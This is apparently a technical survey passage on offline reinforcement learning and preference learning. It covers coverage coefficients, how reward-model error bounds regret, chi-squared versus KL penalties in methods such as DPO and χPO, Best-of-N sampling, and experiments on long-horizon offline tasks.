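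A combination lock with 20 binary digits illustrates the difficulty. If each digit in the data was chosen by a coin flip, about one in a million trajectories contains the right code. Among 100,000 trajectories, the chance of even one success is about 9%, and each failure rules out just one code. An online learner that sees only whether the lock opened does little better, since it also rules out one code per attempt. If the data included which digits were right, one trajectory would be enough to work out the whole code.

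The lock has a Markov data policy and a small step coefficient, and it fails only the requirement of additive rewards. Storing all earlier actions in the state meets that requirement, because success becomes an ordinary reward at the last step. But the last state-action pair then identifies the whole trajectory, which raises the step coefficient to $2^{20}$. The same change turns any trajectory reward into a sum and any data policy into a Markov policy, but it always makes step coverage as demanding as trajectory coverage. So the results of Zhan and colleagues and of Ren and Xie do not conflict. The better rate requires a single description of the process in which rewards add up, the data policy is Markov and the step coefficient is small.

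For outcomes between a sum and a product of the step rewards, Ren and Xie give a polynomial guarantee if two further coefficients are moderate. The reward process coefficient compares the squared differences between two candidate step-reward functions with the squared difference between the outcomes they predict. It is about 10 million for two opposite codes in the lock. The Bellman inverse coefficient measures how much of a difference in step rewards remains in the targets of the Bellman update. The guarantee also restricts how each step's reward can combine with the later outcome, and both sums and products meet this restriction.

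A problem with a large reward process coefficient is not necessarily hard. Even when the outcome is an ordinary sum of per-step rewards, the coefficient is infinite if the class contains two reward functions that differ only in moving a fixed bonus from one step to the next. Each trajectory then has the same total under both functions, so the data cannot distinguish them, but both lead to the same best policy.

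Zhan and colleagues study a finer kind of feedback, in which people compare two actions in the same state and the probability of a choice depends on the difference in $Q^\star$. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and all the actions there, but not whole trajectories. The exponential factor then depends on the range of differences in $Q^\star$ between actions, which can be far smaller than the range of total rewards. If the best action is better than the others by a fixed gap, the regret shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. However, the model makes the strong assumption that people judge an action by what would happen if every later decision were the best possible.

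### Answers from a language model

When a language model writes an answer, each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, so the last state-action pair contains the whole answer. As Jia and colleagues note, step coverage then amounts to trajectory coverage, and their lemma gives no advantage. If the data policy gives each token of a good 20-token answer a probability of 1/2, both coverage coefficients are at least a million.

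Jia and colleagues also analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used direct alignment algorithm. Their guarantee depends on the step coefficient, and they expect it to be most useful in settings such as robotics, where the state does not store the whole history. It assumes deterministic transitions and requires

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\right|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{\beta}$$

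for every candidate policy and trajectory, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the data and $\beta$ is the weight of the relative-entropy penalty. This excludes deterministic policies and limits the trajectory coefficient to $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $V_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The trajectory coefficient has left the rate, but a limit on it remains among the assumptions.

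*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole answer as a single action. The learner starts from a model $\pi_0$ and must find the policy $\pi^\star$ that maximizes reward minus $\gamma$ times the relative entropy to $\pi_0$. As in the regularized problems with several steps, $\pi^\star$ gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\gamma}$.

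Their lower bound concerns one prompt with $d$ possible answers and $n$ pairs of answers drawn from $\pi_0$. Each answer has a parameter $\theta_i$ that raises or lowers its log-weight relative to $\pi_0$, and the absolute values of these parameters add up to at most $R$. For every estimator, the expected total error of the parameters is at least of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{C(R)}{n}}$$

on some problem, and the relative entropy of $\pi^\star$ from the learned policy is at least of order $\min(C(R)/n,\,1/d^2)$. The quantity $C(R)$ measures how poorly a starting model within distance $R$ can cover the target. It compares the variances of the answers' features under the two policies, which can be much more lenient than comparing probabilities, but in the hard family it still grows like $e^R$.

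In that family, the target spreads its probability almost evenly over the answers, while the starting model nearly always gives the same one. With $R=10$ and ten rare answers, the starting model produces each rare answer about once in 22,000 attempts, so a million pairs contain a particular one only about 91 times. With $R=20$, a particular rare answer has about a 0.4% chance of appearing at all in a million pairs.

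The theorem bounds the error of the learned distribution, not the regret. Under the penalized objective, the regret equals $\gamma$ times the relative entropy of the learned policy from $\pi^\star$. The theorem bounds this relative entropy with the two policies exchanged, and the two versions nearly agree when the policies are close. The theorem does not directly bound regret under the original, unpenalized reward.

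Kim and colleagues show that if the learner can instead collect each new batch of comparisons from its latest model, DPO reaches a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ with about $R^2/\varepsilon^2+C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and for $\gamma$ of order $1/R$. Offline learning, by contrast, needs at least on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

Fresh data thus remove the product of coverage and precision, but the term $C(R)$ remains. Two lower bounds from 2025, by Foster et al. and Xie et al., show why. According to Kim and colleagues, both use a starting model that chooses between two answers and almost never gives the better one. Any learner that starts from such a model, online or offline, needs roughly as many samples as the coverage of the target, which can be exponential in $1/\gamma$.

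For example, suppose the better answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, with $\gamma=0.1$. If the starting model gives the better answer with probability $e^{-10}$, the penalized optimum gives it half the time. But a batch of 1,000 sampled answers has only a 4.4% chance of containing it. Until it appears, every comparison is between two copies of the same answer, which gives the online learner no basis for changing its model. The better answer is then just as unlikely to appear in the next batch. With $\gamma=0.05$ and a starting probability of $e^{-20}$, it takes about 485 million samples on average for the better answer to appear.

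These two results concern the samples needed before learning can begin, whereas the offline bound of Kim and colleagues also describes how slowly the error falls afterwards. The obstacle is that the learner can obtain answers only by sampling from its model. Adding the better answer to the comparisons by hand would remove this obstacle. Kim and colleagues do this systematically by drawing half of each batch from a specially chosen distribution over prompts and answers. Two rounds with on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons each, up to logarithms, are then enough for an error of $\varepsilon$ under the target's own feature variances, with no coverage term. Here $d$ is the number of features. However, finding that distribution requires optimizing over all possible answers to every prompt.

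## How far low reward-model error can limit regret

Suppose a reward model trained on labels has low error on the data distribution. The learner's regret still depends on how it uses the model and on which policy the learner is compared with. Both matter even in a one-step problem, such as choosing an answer to a prompt.

### From reward error to value error

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of answers in the data, $r$ the true reward, $\hat r$ the model and $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_\mu[(\hat r-r)^2]$ the reward-model error. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average reward under the model. Weighting each answer $y$ by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ turns an average over the policy's answers into an average over the data:

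$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\big(\hat r(y)-r(y)\big)\Big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\big[(\pi/\mu)^2\big]}\;\varepsilon\ =\ \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\;\varepsilon.$$

Here $\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)=\mathbb E_\mu[(\pi/\mu-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the data distribution and grows as the two differ. The quantity $\bar C^\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$ is the average of $\pi/\mu$ over answers sampled from the policy. The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is the largest value of this ratio, so $\bar C^\pi$ is at most $C^\pi$ and can be much smaller.

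With several steps, occupancy measures replace the answer probabilities, and the right-hand side of the inequality is multiplied by the number of steps. The inequality can be close to exact. In the clinic whose doctors almost never treated improved patients, the reward-model error was 0.001 and the policy that treats everybody had $\bar C^\pi\approx162$. The bound on that policy's value error is $2\sqrt{162\times0.001}\approx0.81$, and the learned reward overestimated its return by 0.80.

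Now let $\hat\pi$ be the greedy policy, which maximizes $\hat J$. For any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^{\pi}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^{\hat\pi}}.$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return. The result has the same form as the bound $u_c+u_g$ for greedy choice in a bandit, with $\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C}$ as the uncertainty. In the clinic, the best policy contributes 0.11 to this bound and the selected policy 0.81.

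### A rare answer that may be the best one

Suppose there are two answers. Answer $a$ is worth 0.9, and the model rates it correctly. Answer $b$ makes up 0.1% of the data, and the model rates it 1. In the good world $b$ is worth 1, and in the bad world it is worth 0. The reward-model error is zero in the good world and 0.001 in the bad one. With 500 randomly chosen labels, the learner has no label for $b$ about 61% of the time, and then it cannot tell the worlds apart.

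A learner that chooses $b$ with probability $p$ has a regret of $0.1(1-p)$ in the good world and $0.9p$ in the bad one.

| Rule | Probability of $b$ | Regret in the good world | Regret in the bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always $a$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Best randomized rule | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Copy the data distribution | 0.001 | 0.0999 | 0.0009 |

No rule has a worst-case regret below 0.09. If we weight the good world by 0.9 and the bad world by 0.1, the average regret is $0.09(1-p)+0.09p=0.09$ for every $p$, and the larger of the two regrets is at least this average.

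If $b$ made up one answer in a million, the reward-model error would be at most 0.000001, but the first three rows of the table would stay the same. No threshold on the error alone can therefore guarantee low regret. In the bound, $\bar C^\pi$ for the policy that always chooses $b$ rises from a thousand to a million, which offsets the smaller $\varepsilon$ and keeps $\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}$ at 1.

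Whether a method avoids the mismatch between low reward-model error and high regret depends on the comparison policy. If the comparison is with the best policy in each possible world, no method here achieves low regret in all of them, because even the best randomized rule has a regret of 0.09.

Low regret against every well-covered policy is a weaker requirement, and the rule that always chooses $a$ meets it. A policy that chooses $b$ 1% of the time has $\bar C^\pi\approx1.08$ and earns at most 0.001 more than this rule. One that chooses $b$ 10% of the time has $\bar C^\pi\approx10.8$ and earns at most 0.01 more. Only policies that choose $b$ most of the time can beat the rule by nearly 0.1, and the data cover those policies very poorly.

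A method may also aim only to stay near a known reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. The same calculation as before gives

$$|J(\pi)-J(\mu)|\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the data. This needs no reward model at all, but it limits the possible improvement as much as the possible loss. Suppose half the recorded answers are worth 0.9 and the other half nothing. The reference earns 0.45, and a policy that stays very close to it earns about the same. Giving only the good answers would earn 0.9 with $\bar C^\pi=2$, so a learner that competes with every well-covered policy would have to find that improvement.

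### The same limit for every reward-learning method

The bound of 0.09 does not depend on how the learner represents rewards, because the two-world argument covers every method that turns a dataset into a policy.

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same labels, for example from different random starting points. If the models disagree about $b$, the learner can take this as a warning and avoid $b$. But the disagreement does not reveal the true reward of $b$, and if all the models rate $b$ close to 1, their agreement adds no evidence because none of them had a label for $b$.

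DPO has no separate reward model, but the same gap appears in its loss. A comparison in which a person preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$ enters the loss only through

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-)}.$$

Halving the probability of every recorded answer leaves this difference unchanged. A sufficiently flexible policy could therefore move half its probability to an answer that nobody compared, without changing the loss. The policy class and the training procedure, not the labels, then determine how much probability that answer receives.

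Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a common version in which the expert picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If $a$ and $b$ were the only options, the expert would pick $b$ 52% of the time in the good world and 29% in the bad one, so a modest number of demonstrations would identify the world. This inference relies on the assumption about how the expert chooses. If the expert never had $b$ as an option, the demonstrations would look the same in both worlds and the limit of 0.09 would apply again.

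New labels can distinguish the two worlds because the worlds produce different data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer $b$ to $a$ 52% of the time in one world and 29% in the other, so about 45 comparisons of $a$ with $b$ are enough to identify the world with a 5% error rate. A developer who instead compared random pairs from the data distribution would need about 22,500 pairs to get 45 that include both $a$ and $b$.

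A structural assumption can also settle the question by ruling out one of the worlds. If rewards are linear in known features, and the features of $b$ are the average of those of two well-covered answers with rewards 0.9 and 0.7, then $b$ has reward 0.8. But the learner needs a reason to believe that rewards are linear, because the data contain no label for $b$ to check the prediction against.

### Greedy and pessimistic reward fitting

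Zhu and colleagues study the linear case in detail. Each answer has $d$ known features, and the learner fits the parameter vector $\theta$ to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood. Let $\Sigma$ be the average, over the compared pairs, of the outer product of each feature difference with itself. With probability $1-\delta$, the fitted vector satisfies

$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\ \lesssim\ \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n},$$

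where $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The left-hand side is the average squared error of the predicted reward differences on the recorded pairs, so the model becomes accurate on the data whether or not they cover the answers well.

Zhu and colleagues then construct a problem with four actions in which greedy choice has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. A pessimistic learner using the same fitted vector has a regret of at most order $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ on this problem. It scores each policy by the lowest return that any plausible parameter vector would give,

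$$(\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\big\|,$$

where $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $f$ is the width of the confidence region.

The fixed vector $v$ serves the same purpose as the reference distribution in FREEHAND. Suppose two answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information about the second coordinate of $\theta$ but none about the first. Without $v$, the uncertainty about each answer's reward would be infinite, although the learner only has to pick the better one. Setting $v=(1,0)$ removes the shared coordinate. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

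The bound on the pessimistic learner's regret relative to any comparison policy depends on how well the data cover that policy's features. For a fixed reward range, this bound is optimal up to constants. For $\Lambda\ge2$, $d>6$ and enough data, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem where the best policy's uncertainty norm is at most $\Lambda$.

In a simulation of the four-action problem with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions, the fitted vector's error on the data shrank as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy remained poor. The pessimistic learner's regret approached zero. Zhu and colleagues designed this problem to make greedy choice fail, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not show how often such failures occur in practice.

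They also argue that their analysis supports the penalty InstructGPT's developers placed on drifting from the original model. Later work also finds that a penalty can act as pessimism, but that the usual one, relative entropy, is too weak.

### Relative entropy against the chi-squared penalty

Relative entropy, or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\mu)$ over the policy's answers. For the policy that always chooses $b$, it is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, while the chi-squared divergence is 999. If $b$ were ten times rarer, the KL divergence would rise by only 2.3, but the possible value error at the same reward-model error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$.

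Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore use a chi-squared penalty. In its simplest form, the learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes $\hat J(\pi)-\frac\beta2\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$. Adding the penalty to the earlier calculation gives, for every comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}+\frac\beta2\bar C^\pi+\Big[\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^{\hat\pi}}-\frac\beta2\bar C^{\hat\pi}\Big].$$

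The bracket is never larger than $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, whatever policy the learner selects, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible value error. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}$, the whole bound becomes

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}.$$

This bound does not depend on the selected policy, and neither does the bound $2u_c$ for the lower-confidence-bound rule. The best $\beta$ depends on the comparison policy. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon$ removes that dependence and still gives a guarantee against every policy at once, but for poorly covered policies the bound then grows like $\bar C^\pi$ instead of its square root.

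The two penalties lead to different formulas for the selected policy:

$$\pi_{\chi^2}(y)=\mu(y)\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The chi-squared penalty raises an answer's probability in proportion to its reward above a threshold, while the KL penalty raises it exponentially. In the example with answers $a$ and $b$ and $\beta=0.01$, the chi-squared policy chooses $b$ about 1.1% of the time and the KL policy about 96%.

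A larger $\beta$ would correct the KL policy here. At $\beta=0.03$, it chooses $b$ only 2.7% of the time. But in general, a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to bad answers in the data. Huang and colleagues illustrate this conflict with four answers. A safe answer worth 1/2 makes up half the data, and a worthless one makes up almost all the rest. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each make up $1/(2n)$ of the data. About 14% of the time, a dataset of $n$ comparisons contains neither rare answer, and the fitted model may then give the high reward to the wrong one.

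The learner should still be able to match the safe answer, for which $\bar C^\pi=2$. With $n=10{,}000$, the KL policy loses at least about 0.25 relative to the safe answer for any $\beta$ below 0.054. A chi-squared penalty with $\beta=0.01$ reduces the loss to about 0.001. The KL policy reaches a loss of about 0.01 at $\beta=0.11$, so this problem alone does not show that tuning $\beta$ must fail. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the lower bound to every $\beta$.

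Several researchers have observed DPO training lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. This also happens in the four-answer problem when $\beta$ is small, because DPO moves so much probability to the wrong rare answer that every recorded answer becomes less likely than before training.

Huang and colleagues' practical algorithm, χPO, replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which corresponds to using both a chi-squared and a KL penalty. It includes the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can set an answer's probability to zero, and the learner can then no longer recover the implied reward from the policy. If the policy class contains the best policy for the combined objective and the implied rewards have a limited range, the regret against any policy $\pi$ is of order $\sqrt{\bar C^\pi/n}$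 for a suitable $\beta$. The constant grows exponentially with the reward range, as usual for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

Even this kind of guarantee depends on people's choices reflecting some reward. People may instead prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. A natural goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two preference models in which the data cover such a policy with a coefficient of at most 2. For any algorithm and sample size, in at least one of these models some policy beats the algorithm's output at least 53% of the time on average. The learner can't confirm that a policy is unbeaten without knowing how it compares with answers missing from the data.

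Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on a summarization task, starting from a language model with about a billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline summary, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
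| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of χPO and DPO differ by less than their standard errors. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training is long. Part of this advantage comes from the additional penalty that χPO applies at the same $\beta$, but χPO also kept working across a tenfold change in $\beta$ that made DPO useless.

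### Choosing among sampled answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, treat the reward model as given and ask how well any such procedure can do.

Their lower bound applies to every method that has only the base model and an imperfect reward model. For any $C$ between 16 and the largest value that the base model allows, the regret is at least

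$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

against some comparison policy with $\bar C^\pi\le C$, for some true reward and some reward model with error at most $\varepsilon^2$. The two-answer example gives the same number if $a$ is worth 1/2 instead of 0.9. Then the best rule chooses each answer half the time and has a worst-case regret of 1/4, and the formula with $C=1000$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.001$ also gives 1/4. Sampling more answers cannot lower the bound, because the samples carry no new information about the true reward. The chi-squared guarantee of $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}$ is within a factor of eight of it.

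Best-of-$N$ can do worse. A larger $N$ makes the sample more likely to include a good answer, but it can also raise the chance of returning a given answer to up to $N$ times its probability under the base model, so the possible value error grows to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. In the original example, where $a$ is worth 0.9, Best-of-10 returns $b$ about 1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 returns it about 63% of the time, which gives a regret of 0.57 in the bad world. Best-of-105 returns it about 10% of the time and so matches the best randomized rule, but the right $N$ depends on numbers that the developer usually doesn't know.

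Ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of Best-of-$N$ is at most of order $\bar C^\pi/N+\varepsilon\sqrt N$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Choosing $N$ to minimize this bound gives a rate of $(\bar C^\pi\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, and a matching lower bound shows that Best-of-$N$ cannot improve the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in general. For $\bar C^\pi=10$ and $\varepsilon^2=10^{-6}$, this rate is about 0.022, compared with 0.003 for the square-root rate $(\bar C^\pi\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$. Best-of-$N$ reaches the square-root rate if one measures coverage by the largest ratio $C^\pi$ instead of $\bar C^\pi$ and chooses $N$ well.

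Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared policy without training a new model. It uses $N$ sampled answers to estimate the threshold $\lambda$, then accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its learned reward exceeds the threshold. The penalty $\beta$ controls caution separately from $N$, so the guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, about $1/\beta$ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Sampling from the KL policy in the same way can take about $e^{1/\beta}$ samples. For $\beta=0.05$, that is about 485 million samples, compared with about 20 for the chi-squared policy.

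Huang and colleagues tested Best-of-$N$ and the pessimistic method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). With the language model Phi-3-Mini, 8,192 samples and the smallest of four reward models, Best-of-$N$ reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, Best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%.

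The comparison favours the pessimistic method because it used the best $\beta$ for each task but a fixed $N$. Even so, many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because answers in these tasks are marked only as right or wrong. One optimal policy is then the base model restricted to correct answers. The ratio of this policy's probability to the base model's is the same for every correct answer, so the average and largest ratios are equal, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned Best-of-$N$ is nearly optimal.

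### Faster rates for a penalized objective

In the work on chi-squared penalties, the penalty is a tool, and regret still measures the true reward. Another group of papers makes the penalty part of the goal. The learner must maximize

$$J_\eta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and its regret compares it with the policy that maximizes this objective. As in regularized decision processes, the objective curves around its maximum, so a small error in the rewards costs only about its square. This allows sample sizes of order $1/\varepsilon$ for a regret of $\varepsilon$, where the ordinary objective needs $1/\varepsilon^2$. (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the target regret.)

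*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gives a lower bound of order $\eta\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the reward class. It gives an upper bound of order $\max(\eta^2D^2,\,\eta/\varepsilon)\log\mathcal N$, where $D$ is a coverage coefficient of the reference policy. The upper bound relies on two-stage sampling rather than one fixed dataset.

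For fixed data, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains that earlier analyses achieved $1/\varepsilon$ only under all-policy coverage. Under single-policy coverage they achieved $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the penalty cancelled out of the proofs, which did not use the curvature. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning in this setting. The data must cover the policy that maximizes the penalized objective.

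These results are compatible with the limit of 0.09 in the two-answer example because they measure regret against the penalized optimum. With the data distribution as the reference and $1/\eta=0.1$, a learner that trusts the model chooses $b$ about 0.27% of the time. This is exactly the penalized optimum in the good world, and the penalized regret in the bad world is 0.0024. But the ordinary regret in the good world is 0.0997, because the penalized optimum almost never gives the best answer.

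A bound on penalized regret gives a bound on ordinary regret, because a policy's ordinary advantage over the learner is at most its penalized advantage plus $\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This extra term is $6.9/\eta$ for the policy that always chooses $b$. Keeping it at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta\ge6.9/\varepsilon$, so a sample size of order $\eta/\varepsilon$ becomes at least of order $6.9/\varepsilon^2$.

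## What experiments with incomplete data show

The lower bounds concern the hardest problem in a family, whereas experiments test a few algorithms on a few problems. An algorithm can therefore score well on a benchmark without contradicting a lower bound, because the benchmark may not include the hardest problem. If it scores badly, another algorithm might still succeed with the same data. The most informative experiments either test other algorithms on the same data or change one property of the data at a time.

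### Long tasks with a billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove poor coverage as an obstacle and then tested whether more data would solve long tasks. It used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a public collection of simulated offline control problems. In one task a robot arm must move eight cubes, in two it must solve button puzzles, and in the fourth a humanoid robot must cross a giant maze. Scripted policies that pursued random goals produced between 1 million and 1 billion transitions for each task.

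None of the four standard methods, one that imitates the data and three that learn values, solved all the tasks even with a billion transitions. All four failed completely with eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but still did not master them.

The main confound is poor coverage. Park and colleagues checked for it by showing that data from the same scripts were enough for versions of the task with fewer objects. But the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of cubes, so data that cover two cubes well may cover eight poorly. Stronger evidence is that other methods did much better with the same data, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

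A smaller experiment removes the doubt about coverage. It uses a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action leads to the next state, the wrong one leads back to the start, and every step carries a penalty of 1 until the learner reaches the end. The learner sees the result of every action, unlike in the lock that reveals only final success. The data contain all state-action pairs equally often, so the best policy has a coverage coefficient of about 2. A tabular learner could solve the longest lock with one record of each of its 8,192 pairs.

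Park and colleagues trained neural networks with two versions of Q-learning. The usual version computes each target from the estimated value one step later. The other adds the rewards from 64 recorded steps to the estimated value after them. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true $Q^\star$, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

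An uncancelled bias of 0.01 per update would add up to about 41 over 4,096 successive updates and to 0.64 over 64. In the first state, the wrong action wastes only one step, so the values of the two actions differ by 1 out of about 4,100. The accumulated error is also largest there, and a policy that gets this comparison wrong never leaves the first state. The experiment therefore shows one-step learning with neural networks failing on a problem that is information-theoretically easy.

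Multi-step targets also improved a standard method on many of the robot tasks without any change to its network. On others, performance improved when the policy first chose an intermediate goal and then imitated the data to reach it. SHARSA, which combines both ideas, and its variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all.

Multi-step targets resemble the algorithm behind the positive results for whole trajectories, which follows the recorded path through states where the choice of action hardly matters. But targets with a fixed number of steps follow the path even where the choice does matter, so poor recorded actions bias them. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that continues along the recorded path only if the estimated value of the recorded action is at least as high as that of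 the best of several actions sampled from an imitation policy. The method avoided the failures of both fixed-step versions on a combination lock and did better than earlier horizon-reduction methods on long OGBench tasks.

Other recent methods also vary how far ahead the learner looks. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) reports better results than fixed-horizon methods across 50 OGBench tasks, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) reports gains across 100, some with very poor data. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) reaches longer horizons with a learned model that predicts the effect of several actions at once. These comparisons are between whole algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of the horizon as cleanly as the lock does.

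Shortening the horizon can also discard necessary information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no random transitions. For example, if a reward arrives eleven steps after the choice that earns it, a learner using ten-step segments cannot tell which choice is better unless it also estimates what comes after each segment.

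### Changing what the data cover

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tests coverage more directly, on scheduling problems. Its offline learner had done better with broad data, such as uniformly random schedules, but this might have been because the algorithm suited random data. The experiment therefore added exploratory schedules to data from standard heuristics, so that the combined data kept much of the heuristics' structure. In one version, each problem had 200 schedules from a genetic algorithm and 50 exploratory ones.

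More exploration reduced the gaps in both coverage and performance, although the p-value at one exploration level was a borderline 0.054. The mixed datasets contained more schedules than the random ones, so coverage was not the only difference. The paper therefore presents the result as supporting evidence, not as proof that coverage alone was the cause.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, had earlier compared noisy and nearly noise-free expert data on a maze task and a hand-manipulation task. More noise made the recorded actions worse but spread the data over more states, and performance generally improved. The learners were trained with correct rewards, so they could learn which of the extra actions were bad.

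In the same study, Park and colleagues tested whether offline methods most needed better value estimates. In 15,488 runs over eight environments, they separately varied the amount of data used to estimate values and the amount used to turn those values into a policy. One way of choosing the policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. Another adjusts the policy's actions to raise their estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the data. The second was better or about as good in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with the same value-learning method, the first scored 99 on average and the second 191.

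Here, one procedure made better use of the same information than another. By contrast, no procedure can close the gap between estimation and decision in the theorem of Liu and colleagues.

Even a good procedure can do badly in states missing from the data. The 2024 study measured how far a policy's actions were from an expert's on training states, held-out states from the same distribution, and states the policy visited. When learners continued training online, often only the error on visited states fell, and this error was also the best predictor of performance. As in an error–regret mismatch, accuracy on the data distribution was a weak predictor of accuracy in the states the policy visited. However, distance from one expert is an imperfect measure, because a policy can act differently and do equally well.

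The 2025 study of long horizons followed up on this work with more expressive policies and datasets 100 times as large, and found that errors in the estimated values could still prevent learning. This is consistent with the earlier study, where value learning mattered more than the choice of policy only in a maze with long trajectories and rare rewards.

### Features from a trained network

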